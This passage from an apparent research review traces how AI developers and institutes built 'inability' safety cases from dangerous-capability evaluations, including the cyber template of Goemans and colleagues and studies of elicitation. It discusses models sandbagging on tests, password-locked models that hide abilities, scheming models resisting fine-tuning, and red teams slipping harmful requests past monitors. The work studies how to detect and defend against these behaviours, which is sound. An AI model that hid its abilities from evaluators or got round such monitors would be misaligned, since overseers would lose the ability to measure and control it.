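Difficulty is also an awkward unit because it is hard to say whether the gap between the second and fourth tasks is larger than the gain from a year of better scaffolding. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes developers setting their safety buffers in effective compute or in months. A developer can compare a six-month buffer directly with the time until the next round of tests, but it has to predict how quickly models will improve. If progress speeds up, six months of expected improvement could take only three.

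AISI adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. Near the threshold there is less room for error, so it matters more whether the tests reflect real abilities, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging.

### Why the argument would not last

Clymer and colleagues rate each type of evidence for practicality, maximum strength and scalability. They label dangerous capability evaluations strong in practicality, meaning that a leading AI company could run them within a year without fundamental research advances. In their explanation they lower this to "moderate - strong", because understanding the assumptions behind the tests could take significant research.

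The rating for maximum strength is also strong, meaning that the evaluations could bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level without help from other arguments, provided the margin of safety is large. Clymer and colleagues use the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even an argument about a model this weak needs a large margin because, as they note, it is hard to rule out that new scaffolding will make a model dangerous after release.

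Scalability, by contrast, is weak. To earn a moderate rating, an argument would have to work for AI systems that can automate at least half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in one of the world's ten largest economies. Such systems would probably have some of the abilities that the evaluations look for, which would make it harder to argue that they are incapable of serious harm. For example, a system that can do half of a country's office work could probably earn enough money online to pay for its own computers.

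This began to affect companies' decisions within about a year. In 2025, several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) goes further and says there is a strong case for dropping the inability branch from a safety case that relies mainly on control.

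The five subclaims remain useful even then. Clymer and colleagues also use them to support control arguments, in which the developer claims that users and AI systems cannot get around the restrictions. The proxy task might be to slip a harmful request past a monitor, but evaluators still have to show that they elicited the model's full ability and that the red team tried the right strategies. The red team gains one advantage because it knows how the defenses work, which an outside attacker may not.

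### The AI Safety Institute's statement

On August 23, 2024, AISI (now the AI Security Institute) published *Safety cases at AISI*, which announced a research program on safety cases for more advanced AI systems. The institute, a government body that tested leading models itself, accepted the inability argument for existing models. It wrote that they lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as humans irreversibly losing control of AI, "so arguments based on capabilities evaluations suffice".

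The statement covers only certain severe risks and only the models that existed at the time, and the post cites no test results to support it. AISI also thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for significantly more advanced models. Researchers disagreed widely, for example, about whether such models would try to subvert safety measures.

AISI also raised a problem with negative evidence. A red team's failure to find a way to cause harm is reassuring only if there are positive reasons to think the search was reliable, such as the team being capable and having a strong incentive to succeed. Clymer and colleagues had made a similar demand in their subclaim about competitive red teams.

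Conclusions about the abilities of existing models can quickly become outdated. In 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish, though cyberattacks are a different risk from loss of control.

### A numerical limit and an expiry condition

In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case that combines an inability argument with a numerical risk limit, which is a yearly probability of 10^-7 for an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The case covers a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters that took 10^26 computing operations to train.

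This limit is within the very wide range that regulators use elsewhere. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities considered a yearly probability of 10^-4 unacceptable and 10^-6 acceptable. Swiss authorities set the corresponding limits for fixed installations and tunnels at 10^-9 and 10^-11. The limit in the AI sketch is a thousand times stricter than the British limit for unacceptable risk and a hundred times looser than the Swiss equivalent. It is also 10,000 times stricter than the 0.1% in Clymer and colleagues' example, if their deployment period is one year.

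Capability evaluations can't directly support a probability this small. In the earlier example, reviewers were 98% confident in each of the five subclaims. To meet a limit of 10^-7, the probability of a catastrophe when the argument fails would have to be about one in a million. The evidence Buhl and colleagues list for their sketch includes a report on possible risks, a consultation with experts on where to set the capability limits, evaluation results, a report by outside red-teamers and a forecast of later improvements. All of this is relevant, but none of it shows that the probability is that low. They present the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

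Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions. There had been few incidents to learn from, so the estimates relied heavily on models and expert judgment. They recommended that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds and base their decisions mainly on those capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

The sketch includes a one-year allowance for better prompting and scaffolding, and a buffer for further training that uses more than 10% of the computing power used for the original training. Anthropic's 2023 policy considered only improvements that would cost less than 1% as much as the model's total training.

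The case expires once improvements exceed these allowances. If it allows for a year's worth of improvement in scaffolding and that improvement arrives in four months, the case lasts only four months. The developer will notice that the case has expired only if it keeps measuring what people can do with the model after release.

### Obeying a threshold and justifying it

A safety case differs from the safety frameworks that AI companies had begun to publish, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework is a company's policy for managing the risks of all its most advanced systems, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting. According to Buhl and colleagues, sixteen companies had committed to publishing frameworks and four had done so by October 2024. By February 2025 there were more than eleven, according to Buhl, Hilton and colleagues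 (2025), in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*

Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case documenting that a developer followed its framework must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. In the earlier apprentice example, the model scored four challenges below the threshold, so a developer that released it would have obeyed its framework. Its safety case would also have to explain why a model slightly less skilled than an apprentice is safe to give to anyone with a free account. If a thousand such models working together could shut down a power grid, the threshold is too high, even if the score is accurate.

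Clymer and colleagues had reconstructed the short argument behind a rule in Anthropic's policy that required stricter security for models that could survive and replicate on the internet. In their reconstruction, the argument is that a system is probably safe if it can't replicate on its own, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors its actions well enough. Writing the argument out lets critics challenge a particular part of it, for example by objecting that a model that can't replicate could still help a terrorist.

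Koessler and colleagues describe a way to derive a capability threshold instead of just choosing one. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. They observed that companies setting thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defenses.

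Evidence for thresholds was still limited in 2024. Buhl and colleagues list expert surveys, threat modeling, public consultation, human uplift studies and forecasts, which they describe as relatively early-stage methods. They nevertheless thought developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, and advised them to start by writing down the reasoning implicit in their existing frameworks and model reports. They also recommended that developers commit to not releasing future generations of systems until a safety case had passed internal review. For those systems, developers might need arguments based on control or trustworthiness, for which there were no well-established methods, and a mistake could cause far more harm.

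## November 2024: a complete template for cyber capabilities

On November 14, 2024, AISI announced a safety case template that some of its researchers had written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The earlier examples of threat models and proxy tasks come from this template, by Goemans and colleagues. Other papers had outlined parts of a safety case for frontier AI, but none contained a detailed template for a full argument.

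AISI saw the template as a way to spell out the argument that people had been making implicitly with their capability evaluations. It thought that writing the argument down let people see exactly where they disagreed and made it easier to see how the argument might fail for future systems. Many disagreements came up while others were commenting on the paper.

Goemans and colleagues chose cyberattacks because the near-term risk is fairly well established and researchers understand the routes to harm better than in most other areas. They chose an inability argument because it is the simplest and best understood kind. The template covers the decision to deploy a hypothetical AI system, and a developer would fill in the details of a real one.

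The argument starts with a broad claim about safety and breaks it down in stages into narrower claims that test results can support directly. Each stage depends on a side-claim. Goemans and colleagues suggest evidence or further arguments for five of the eight side-claims and leave the other three as unsupported assumptions.

### The overall objective

The template's top-level claim is the objective of a full safety case, that the system's overall risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues include it only to show where the cyber argument would fit. They leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable, since that depends on the system's benefits.

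The limit does not define "unacceptable" with a number. The sketch that Buhl and colleagues had published a month earlier did use a numerical limit, a yearly probability of 10^-7, although Buhl and Schuett worked on both papers. Goemans and colleagues explain that nobody could yet measure the risk of frontier AI reliably enough to compare it with a number, so tying test scores to a numerical limit would "suggest a level of calculability and rigour" that did not exist. They concede that a verbal limit leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

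Koessler and colleagues found that regulators very rarely use qualitative risk limits. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An engineer can compare an estimated failure rate with that figure. Without a numerical limit, two reviewers of an AI safety case could agree about every test score and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. But a numerical limit may also give a company an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

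Later attempts at measurement support the cautious choice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of cyberattack, using an AI system's benchmark scores to estimate the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, their chance of success and the damage they would do. Nine human experts provided estimates for one type of attack, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The paper recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most criteria for accepting risk in frontier AI are still capability thresholds.

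The template first breaks the objective down by type of risk. Besides cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues mention loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The side-claim is that the list includes every major type of risk, and that risks that are acceptable separately are also acceptable together. The second part is needed because ten types of risk, each just below the same limit, could add up to almost ten times that limit. To support the side-claim, a developer could use assessments by government bodies and other third parties, or standard hazard analyses in which engineers list the ways a system could fail and trace the consequences.

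The rest of the template develops only the cyber branch. Its main claim, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In a real safety case, the developer would also have to specify the kind of deployment, such as gradual release to selected customers or publication of the model's weights.

### Conventional and novel attacks

Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use well-understood techniques that are currently observed, and novel ones, which would use methods nobody knows yet. The claim about conventional attacks is a typical inability claim, that the system would not uplift attackers in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. For novel attacks, the claim is that the system poses no risk.

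Evaluators can list known types of attack and test whether a model helps with them, but they can't design a proxy task for a method nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues therefore replace testing with monitoring after release. The developer needs evidence that it monitors both the use of its system and the wider threat landscape, that it will revise the safety case if it discovers a new risk, and that it has an emergency procedure for taking the system offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues add that earlier language models had not led to novel cyberattacks, and that it was speculative whether future systems would.

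This part of the case is no longer an inability argument, because it depends on how quickly the developer reacts. The evidence is also weaker than the claim, because a good emergency procedure can limit the harm from a new kind of attack but can't show that there is no risk of one.

Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters. The harm could happen faster than the developer can notice and respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product or withdraw it from the market. They answer neither, but write that a full safety case should include mitigations for both.

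Barrett and colleagues filled in this branch with hypothetical details. They suppose that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This claim depends on three others, about the time needed for monitoring, revising the safety case and carrying out the emergency procedure. The side-claim is that these activities follow one another without delay. If they take three, two and two days, a one-day wait for a manager's approval would make the seven-day claim false. A successful test of the emergency procedure would be weak evidence if staff would not follow it under real pressure.

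In the next step of their example, the developer shows that no novel attack in the past caused more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of its detection, and infers that an AI-enabled attack would not do so either. Barrett and colleagues do not present this as a strong argument, and they note that it covers only financial harm. The inference is also strange here, because this branch addresses the possibility that AI could enable attacks unlike any in the past.

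Monitoring is least useful when a developer publishes a model's weights. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer then permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, control access or withdraw the model. In 2026 the institute found that two leading open-weight models had cyber capabilities similar to those of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Withdrawing a closed model might therefore gain a developer only a few months before people can download an equally capable one.

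The side-claim at this step is that conventional and novel attacks together include all cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues assume this without offering support, because they consider the two categories logical opposites. But their definitions are not quite opposites, because an attack that researchers have described but nobody has carried out is neither "currently observed" (conventional) nor "currently unknown" (novel). A developer could fix this by defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional, but then some novel attacks would be foreseeable, and evaluators could test for them.

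### The easiest threat models first

The claim about conventional attacks covers many threat models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues define seven tiers of attacker, from a person with no technical skills, such as a disgruntled worker, to a state that spends between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation. The methods include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, writing malicious software, and spear phishing, which uses personal information to trick someone into revealing secrets. The targets range from well-defended national infrastructure to ordinary businesses. Seven tiers, three methods and three kinds of target would already produce 63 threat models.

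Developers should test at least the easiest of these, because a model that can't help with them probably can't help with harder ones.

Unlike lifting, which depends mostly on strength, an attack depends on many skills, and a model may be good at some and bad at others. It might be unable to guide a beginner through a whole attack but save an expert weeks of work on one specialized step. Murray and colleagues found no uniform pattern across their nine models in whether AI helps low-level or high-level attackers more. Their estimates are uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that a model will always help the weakest attackers first.

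The side-claim is that the developer has selected the right threat models. As evidence, the developer can cite work by authoritative outside groups or have outsiders check its own analysis. The defeater is that governments may keep some methods of attack secret for national security, so even a careful developer could miss one. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities. This may complete the list of threat models, but readers without access to the secret information could not check it.

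### Proxy tasks and score thresholds

From here the template follows a single threat model, in which a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The non-expert might be a data analyst who knows little about security and has several weeks and up to $1,000. Uplift means the system lets this person perform like an attacker from a higher tier. The next tier is the cybersecurity apprentice, with one to three years of professional experience.

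Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges in place of the real attack, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Tasks in the first set range from locating a known flaw using a short description to discovering complex new flaws that existing tools would miss. For each set, the developer defines scores that correspond to the tiers of attacker.

The side-claim is that the tasks and thresholds are adequate, so a score below the threshold means the threat model is not a concern. Goemans and colleagues support this with two further claims.

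One is that the tasks are good indicators of how much the system would help in a real attack, because they resemble the attack's steps or predict success at those steps in some other way. To support this, the developer can run experiments or ask experts. It can also use "prediction evals", which measure how accurately someone can use a model's test results to forecast its behavior in untested conditions.

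The thresholds must also match the skills of real people. The developer can measure those skills by having people attempt the tasks without the model, but volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers and face different practical limits.

A developer under commercial pressure could choose tasks that its model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater and suggest that outsiders validate the tasks or that the tasks follow a common standard. Another defeater is that skills interact, so adding up scores on separate tasks may misrepresent what the system can do in the real world.

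Later tests showed that a model can have strong individual skills and still usually fail to complete an attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which AISI said test skills only in isolation. The model also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

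Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulation, which focused on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the parts that involved ordinary computer networks. A developer that cited this failure as evidence that the model couldn't harm a power plant would be relying on a test that hadn't measured the model's ability to attack the plant's control systems.

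Goemans and colleagues also assume, without evidence, that only the choice of tasks and thresholds affects whether a proxy is adequate. Time limits may also matter. If participants have two hours for each task and real attackers have several weeks, the results could be misleading even with realistic tasks and accurate thresholds.

### Evaluation setups and results

Next, the developer chooses whether to run the tests fully automatically, automatically with hints from a person, or as a human uplift study. Evaluators can vary the hints to find the least help the model needs to succeed.

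Each setup has a separate claim, since one can reveal a danger that another misses. The side-claim is that the chosen setups are sufficient for the threat model. As evidence, Goemans and colleagues propose expert input, such as an analysis of what each kind of test can prove. They do not discuss any defeaters for this step.

Within each setup, the template also replaces the claim about ability with a claim about a score, such as that the system scored no higher than the apprentices. The test results support this claim directly, and the developer can add an independent review to rule out serious errors in how its staff ran or interpreted the test. The substitution relies on the side-claim that the evaluators did enough to elicit the system's ability.

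Goemans and colleagues divide underelicitation into sandbagging and a "prosaic" kind, where evaluators don't try hard enough. Elicitation falls short if it is worse than what the attacker in the threat model could foreseeably achieve, so the attacker's budget matters. In 2026, a run of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) on one of AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, the non-expert with $1,000 could pay for 11 runs, so a single short test would be too little.

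The suggested evidence includes elicitation records that outsiders can review, audits, public rankings of AI agents that reveal new techniques, and fine-tuning results. How to show that elicitation was good enough soon became a separate research topic.

One of several defeaters is that people who discover better techniques may keep them secret. Another is that a state may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of vulnerabilities, and could fine-tune the model more effectively. For both problems, Goemans and colleagues propose setting thresholds conservatively, so that an unexpected improvement doesn't immediately make the system dangerous.

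Fine-tuning is also the template's main evidence against sandbagging. The template argues that a scheming model could not resist fine-tuning without a sudden jump in ability, which is itself a defeater. It considers the models that existed in 2024 very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and sandbagging less relevant to a case that deals only with human misuse. The last of the three unsupported assumptions is that these are the only two important sources of underelicitation.

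### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a developer gives 40 vulnerability-finding tasks to three groups of people. On average, technical non-experts without the model solve 4, non-experts with the model solve 7, and apprentices without the model solve 14.

The model has helped the non-experts, but it has not provided uplift as the template defines it, because they still perform well below the apprentices. It has closed three-tenths of the gap between the two tiers, leaving a margin of safety of seven tasks.

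The margin has to be larger than chance could explain. Suppose one person from each group takes the test, and each task is an independent trial with a success rate of 7/40 for the non-expert using the model and 14/40 for the apprentice. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √(40 × 0.175 × 0.825 + 40 × 0.35 × 0.65), or about 3.9 tasks. A seven-task gap is less than two standard deviations, which is fairly weak evidence. With 25 people in each group, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 0.8. The true figure would be higher because people within a tier differ in skill.

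The table follows the result from the test to the top of the safety case.

| Claim | What else has to be true | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with the model scored 7, below the apprentices' 14 | Staff ran and scored the test correctly | Results, independent review |
| The model can't raise non-experts to apprentice level on these tasks in this setup | Participants got as much out of the model as real attackers would | Evidence about elicitation; **assumption** that no source of underelicitation is missing |
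| It can't do so on these tasks in any relevant setup | Automated tests also stay below the threshold, and the setups are sufficient | More results, expert input |
| It can't do so in a real attack on infrastructure | The tasks and thresholds are realistic, and the tests of exploiting vulnerabilities give a similar result | Experiments, expert input; **assumption** that nothing else affects the proxy's adequacy |
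| It would not uplift any attacker using conventional methods | The other selected threat models also pass, and those left out are no more worrying | Outside work on threat models |
| It poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The developer can deal with novel attacks | Monitoring and response plans; **assumption** that the two categories include all attacks |
| It poses no unacceptable risk overall | The other types of risk are acceptable, separately and together | Separate safety cases, third-party assessments |

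The score of 7 directly supports only the claim in the first row. Most of the support for the claim about cyber risk as a whole comes from elsewhere, and the score has no bearing on novel attacks. A single bad result can have a much larger effect. If an automated agent built from the same model solved 16 tasks, the claim about all relevant setups would be false, even though the uplift study was accurate.

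Now suppose the tasks are unrepresentative. Only 10 of the 40 resemble the software that runs infrastructure, and the other 30 are puzzles of a kind found mainly in competitions. The averages might break down like this:

| Group | Infrastructure-like tasks (10) | Puzzles (30) | Total (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Non-experts with the model | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Apprentices alone | 4 | 10 | 14 |

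On the tasks that matter, the model has raised the non-experts to the apprentices' level. The apprentices' higher total comes entirely from the puzzles. The claim about the score is still true, since the non-experts did solve 7 tasks and the apprentices 14. But the claim that the tasks are good indicators of real attacks fails, and with it the side-claim that the tasks and thresholds are adequate. The developer can therefore no longer use the total as reassurance about infrastructure. Barrett and colleagues call this kind of problem an undercutting defeater.

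A conservative threshold would not have caught the problem, because the model in the example scores 7 and would pass even if the developer allowed a score of no more than 10. That threshold would help protect against better scaffolding or training data, since any model that passed would need to solve at least four more tasks to reach the apprentices' 14. Goemans and colleagues do not say how large such a buffer should be. To find the error, someone has to compare the tasks the participants solved with real systems.

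By 2026, the best models were too capable to show inability on tests at the level used in this example. AISI uses similar tiers for its own tasks, with 18 in a set of 70 at the level of a technical non-expert and 25 at the level of an apprentice. Mythos Preview solved roughly 95% of the institute's non-expert tasks and 85% of its apprentice tasks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two newer models broke into a better-protected simulated network without human help. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, and an inability claim has to hold under that condition. For models like these, a developer needs an argument about safeguards, as AISI had expected in 2024 for more capable systems. That argument would still include some claims about inability, such as that the system isn't capable enough to cause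 harm on purpose.

### Weaknesses that the authors acknowledged

AISI described the template as a proof of concept that contains only some of the arguments a full safety case would need. For instance, it doesn't cover the developer's safety culture or staff training. It also leaves open where the thresholds should be.

Goemans and colleagues end their paper with five problems for further research. They want more detailed evaluations that match particular threat models, and better human uplift studies. They write that an inability case is less credible without reliable data on what people can do with and without a model. In the worked example, the whole argument depends on the apprentices' score of 14, which is reliable only if the apprentices were well chosen and motivated.

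They also acknowledge that they have no systematic way to deal with the defeaters they name. A developer needs to know which ones threaten the whole argument and which are minor, so it can work on the most important first.

A third problem is that the template counts uplift only when attackers rise to a higher tier of skill, although AI can also make attacks larger or more frequent. In the example, the non-experts solve 75% more tasks with the model's help, and this counts as no uplift. In the simplest case, expected harm is the product of the four factors in the work by Murray and colleagues: the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. If a model raises each factor by half, expected harm increases about fivefold (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1), even if no attacker reaches a higher tier. Goemans and colleagues add that the template may have to cover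 AI systems that carry out attacks on their own initiative.

The template also treats claims as binary, so a claim that a developer has supported counts as entirely true, even if the people who wrote it are only fairly confident in it. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability and combining the probabilities through the whole structure. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small part of the template in 2025.

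Goemans and colleagues call the last problem "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. Because these systems are opaque and can do so many things, it is hard to establish that any safety analysis is complete. Six of the template's eight side-claims are about completeness: that the developer has covered the types of risk, the kinds of attack, the relevant threat models, the aspects of a good proxy task, the necessary test setups and the sources of underelicitation. More testing can strengthen the evidence about any item on these lists, but it can't prove that the lists are complete. Goemans and colleagues suggest studying whether several inadequate sources of evidence could together be adequate, and how developers should update a safety case as new evidence arrives.

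## Late 2024 to 2025: stating and supporting the assumptions, above all elicitation

In the same month that Goemans and colleagues published their template, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in *Declare and Justify* that regulators make developers list their assumptions. The paper starts from a conclusion that developers usually leave unstated, that a model is probably not dangerous and is safe to deploy if evaluators can't get it to do well on the proxy tasks. This conclusion depends on three assumptions: that the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail at the dangerous task, and that the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

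Clymer and colleagues had made similar demands in their five subclaims. Barnett and Thiergart also judge which assumptions a developer could justify, and they reach different conclusions for misuse by people and for harm by an AI system acting on its own.

Barnett and Thiergart think all three assumptions may be justifiable for misuse, because evaluators only have to find the routes to harm that attackers would find and get as much out of the model as attackers would. This is hard if the attacker is a government, but possible in principle. For an autonomous system, there is no human attacker to compare with. The system might notice a route to harm that no person has thought of, or carry out an attack in an inhuman way that doesn't require the skill tested by the proxy task. Evaluators would also have to find something close to the true limit of its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart write that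 it is unclear how a developer could justify the assumptions about proxy tasks and elicitation in this case.

### Assumptions about models that do not exist yet

Developers also use evaluations to decide whether to train the next model. They look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this approach.

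| Assumption | Could a developer justify it? |
|---|---|
| The developer has considered every route to harm open to the next model | Perhaps for misuse, but not yet; not for autonomous systems |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for autonomous systems |
| A model must have the precursors before it can have the dangerous capabilities | Not at present |
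| Evaluators fully elicit the precursors | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for autonomous systems |
| The gap in computing power between precursor and danger is wide enough to catch the warning | No, because nobody can predict its size or be sure that it exists |
| The developer tracks everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, especially if the law requires honest reporting |
| The developer's forecasts are accurate | Not without a track record, which nobody has |

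The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy depends on the same assumption about the gap. The buffer works if a model passes through a warning stage that lasts at least as long as the interval between tests. But a precursor and a dangerous capability could have a common cause and appear together. For example, if better long-term planning let a model both exploit a single flaw and run a whole attack, there would be no warning stage, and more frequent tests wouldn't create one.

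Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions with a justification for each, unless publication would be dangerous, and that outside experts review them. Regulators could stop development, and some deployments, if the evaluations reveal too much danger or if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". A developer that couldn't meet this standard should still run the tests, since they provide useful information, but should not claim that they show the system is safe.

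Combined with their own table of verdicts, this proposal is very strict. Barnett and Thiergart think no one can currently justify several of the seven assumptions, so a developer that builds high-risk systems and relies on evaluations to forecast its next model would have to stop. Someone who considers the current models far from dangerous will find that excessive, because a wide margin of safety makes a small error in any one assumption less important. They would presumably answer that the developer measured that margin with the same tests.

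*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, which appeared at about the same time, divides the assumptions differently. It lists four for inability arguments: the developer has identified all the capabilities that could lead to harm; the tests cover all of them, or failure on the existing tests reliably predicts failure on the missing ones; the tasks are realistic; and elicitation is sufficient. The second and third together are roughly equivalent to Barnett and Thiergart's assumption about proxy tasks. Separating them is useful because a developer can fill a gap in coverage by writing more tests, but adding more tasks of the same kind does not make them more realistic.

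The treatment of elicitation is also more lenient in one respect. Evaluators can either bring out performance close to the model's ceiling or know how to extrapolate to the ceiling from the measured score, based on how much elicitation techniques have improved in the past.

Both lists include elicitation, which received more experimental work than the other assumptions. More effort and better tools are the obvious answer to ordinary underelicitation, but they may not work against sandbagging if the model can respond to what the evaluators do.

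### How much evaluators can miss

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) provided the best early evidence on ordinary underelicitation. They reviewed published techniques for improving a finished model, such as giving it tools, prompting it differently, building an agent from it, or generating many answers and choosing the best. Gains on different tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, are hard to compare, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain.

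The gain from a technique is C′/C. C is the computing power used to train a model, and C′ is the estimated computing power needed to train a model that performs as well without the technique as the first does with it. If a model with a web browser matches a model trained with five times as much computing power but no browser, the browser has a gain of 5.

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several kinds of question. The gain was more than 20, and the extra training cost about 0.1% as much as the original training. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests and needed no extra training. An agent built from GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 with basic prompting on a set of programming problems, though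 it used about 80 times as much computing power to run.

Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a capability as present if someone could add it for less than 1% of the training cost, so many of these techniques would fall within its limit. But a technique that evaluators overlooked could use up the policy's buffer. If they tested a model at 99 units of effective compute, just short of the trigger at 100, and missed a technique that multiplies effective compute by 20, the model could perform on the affected tasks like one trained with 1,980 units, well past the danger level of 600.

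This comparison is rough. Most of the techniques help only with certain tasks, while more training tends to help with nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, weren't highly confident in any single estimate, and considered a few of their figures for mathematics implausibly large. They also didn't know how the gains change as models grow. Like Anthropic, they recommended a safety buffer.

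On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common class of software flaw. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. An inability argument based on the first result would have been badly wrong.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* to argue that evaluations can only establish a lower bound on a model's ability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation is as good as it could be. They consider this a fundamental limit of behavioral testing that more thorough tests would not remove.

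Safety cases need an upper bound, but for misuse the bound only has to cover what attackers could achieve, and a developer can give its evaluators advantages that attackers lack. The evaluators can use and fine-tune a version of the model that has no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. If the evaluators still fail, attackers with fewer means will probably fail too.

That argument depends on the weights staying secret. If someone steals or publishes them, attackers have nearly the same access as the evaluators. But Clymer and colleagues had defined the inability claim so that it holds even if the weights are published. A developer that supports its elicitation side-claim with its evaluators' special access is therefore making a narrower argument. It covers only restricted deployment and needs a further side-claim about security.

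### What fine-tuning on good demonstrations can show

Fine-tuning is the usual way to go beyond prompts and scaffolding. It is also the main proposal for dealing with sandbagging, a use that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested in a 2023 post, *When can we trust model evaluations?* *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes a method in which evaluators train the model on examples of the best possible behavior on tasks drawn from the same distribution as the test. If the model then does well on the training tasks, it should have great difficulty appearing unable to do the test tasks, since nothing distinguishes the two sets.

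An ordinary model's true ability is unknown, so researchers can't tell how much of it fine-tuning has recovered. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by building models whose hidden abilities they knew. They trained each model to perform well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance with it.

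They distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but couldn't include a French-English dictionary. A capability is hidden from evaluators if the model possesses it but they don't know a prompt that brings it out.

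Fine-tuning worked well when the demonstrations were good. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, and demonstrations in mathematics could unlock programming. But training on a subject in which the model had never been locked recovered much less.

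When Greenblatt and colleagues used poor demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked model did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below its full ability, no matter how many demonstrations they added. They pointed out that this weakened the conclusions of real evaluations such as Anthropic's test of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where evaluators can recognize a correct answer but can't produce one. This often recovered most of the ability if the locked model already gave a good answer occasionally. It worked much less well on mathematics, where the imitated model was very weak, so the training had few successes to reinforce.

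A developer that wants to use fine-tuning as evidence therefore has several things to defend. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* names three assumptions:

- The model can't resist the training.
- Whoever or whatever produced the demonstrations is at least as capable as the model would be if it weren't sandbagging.
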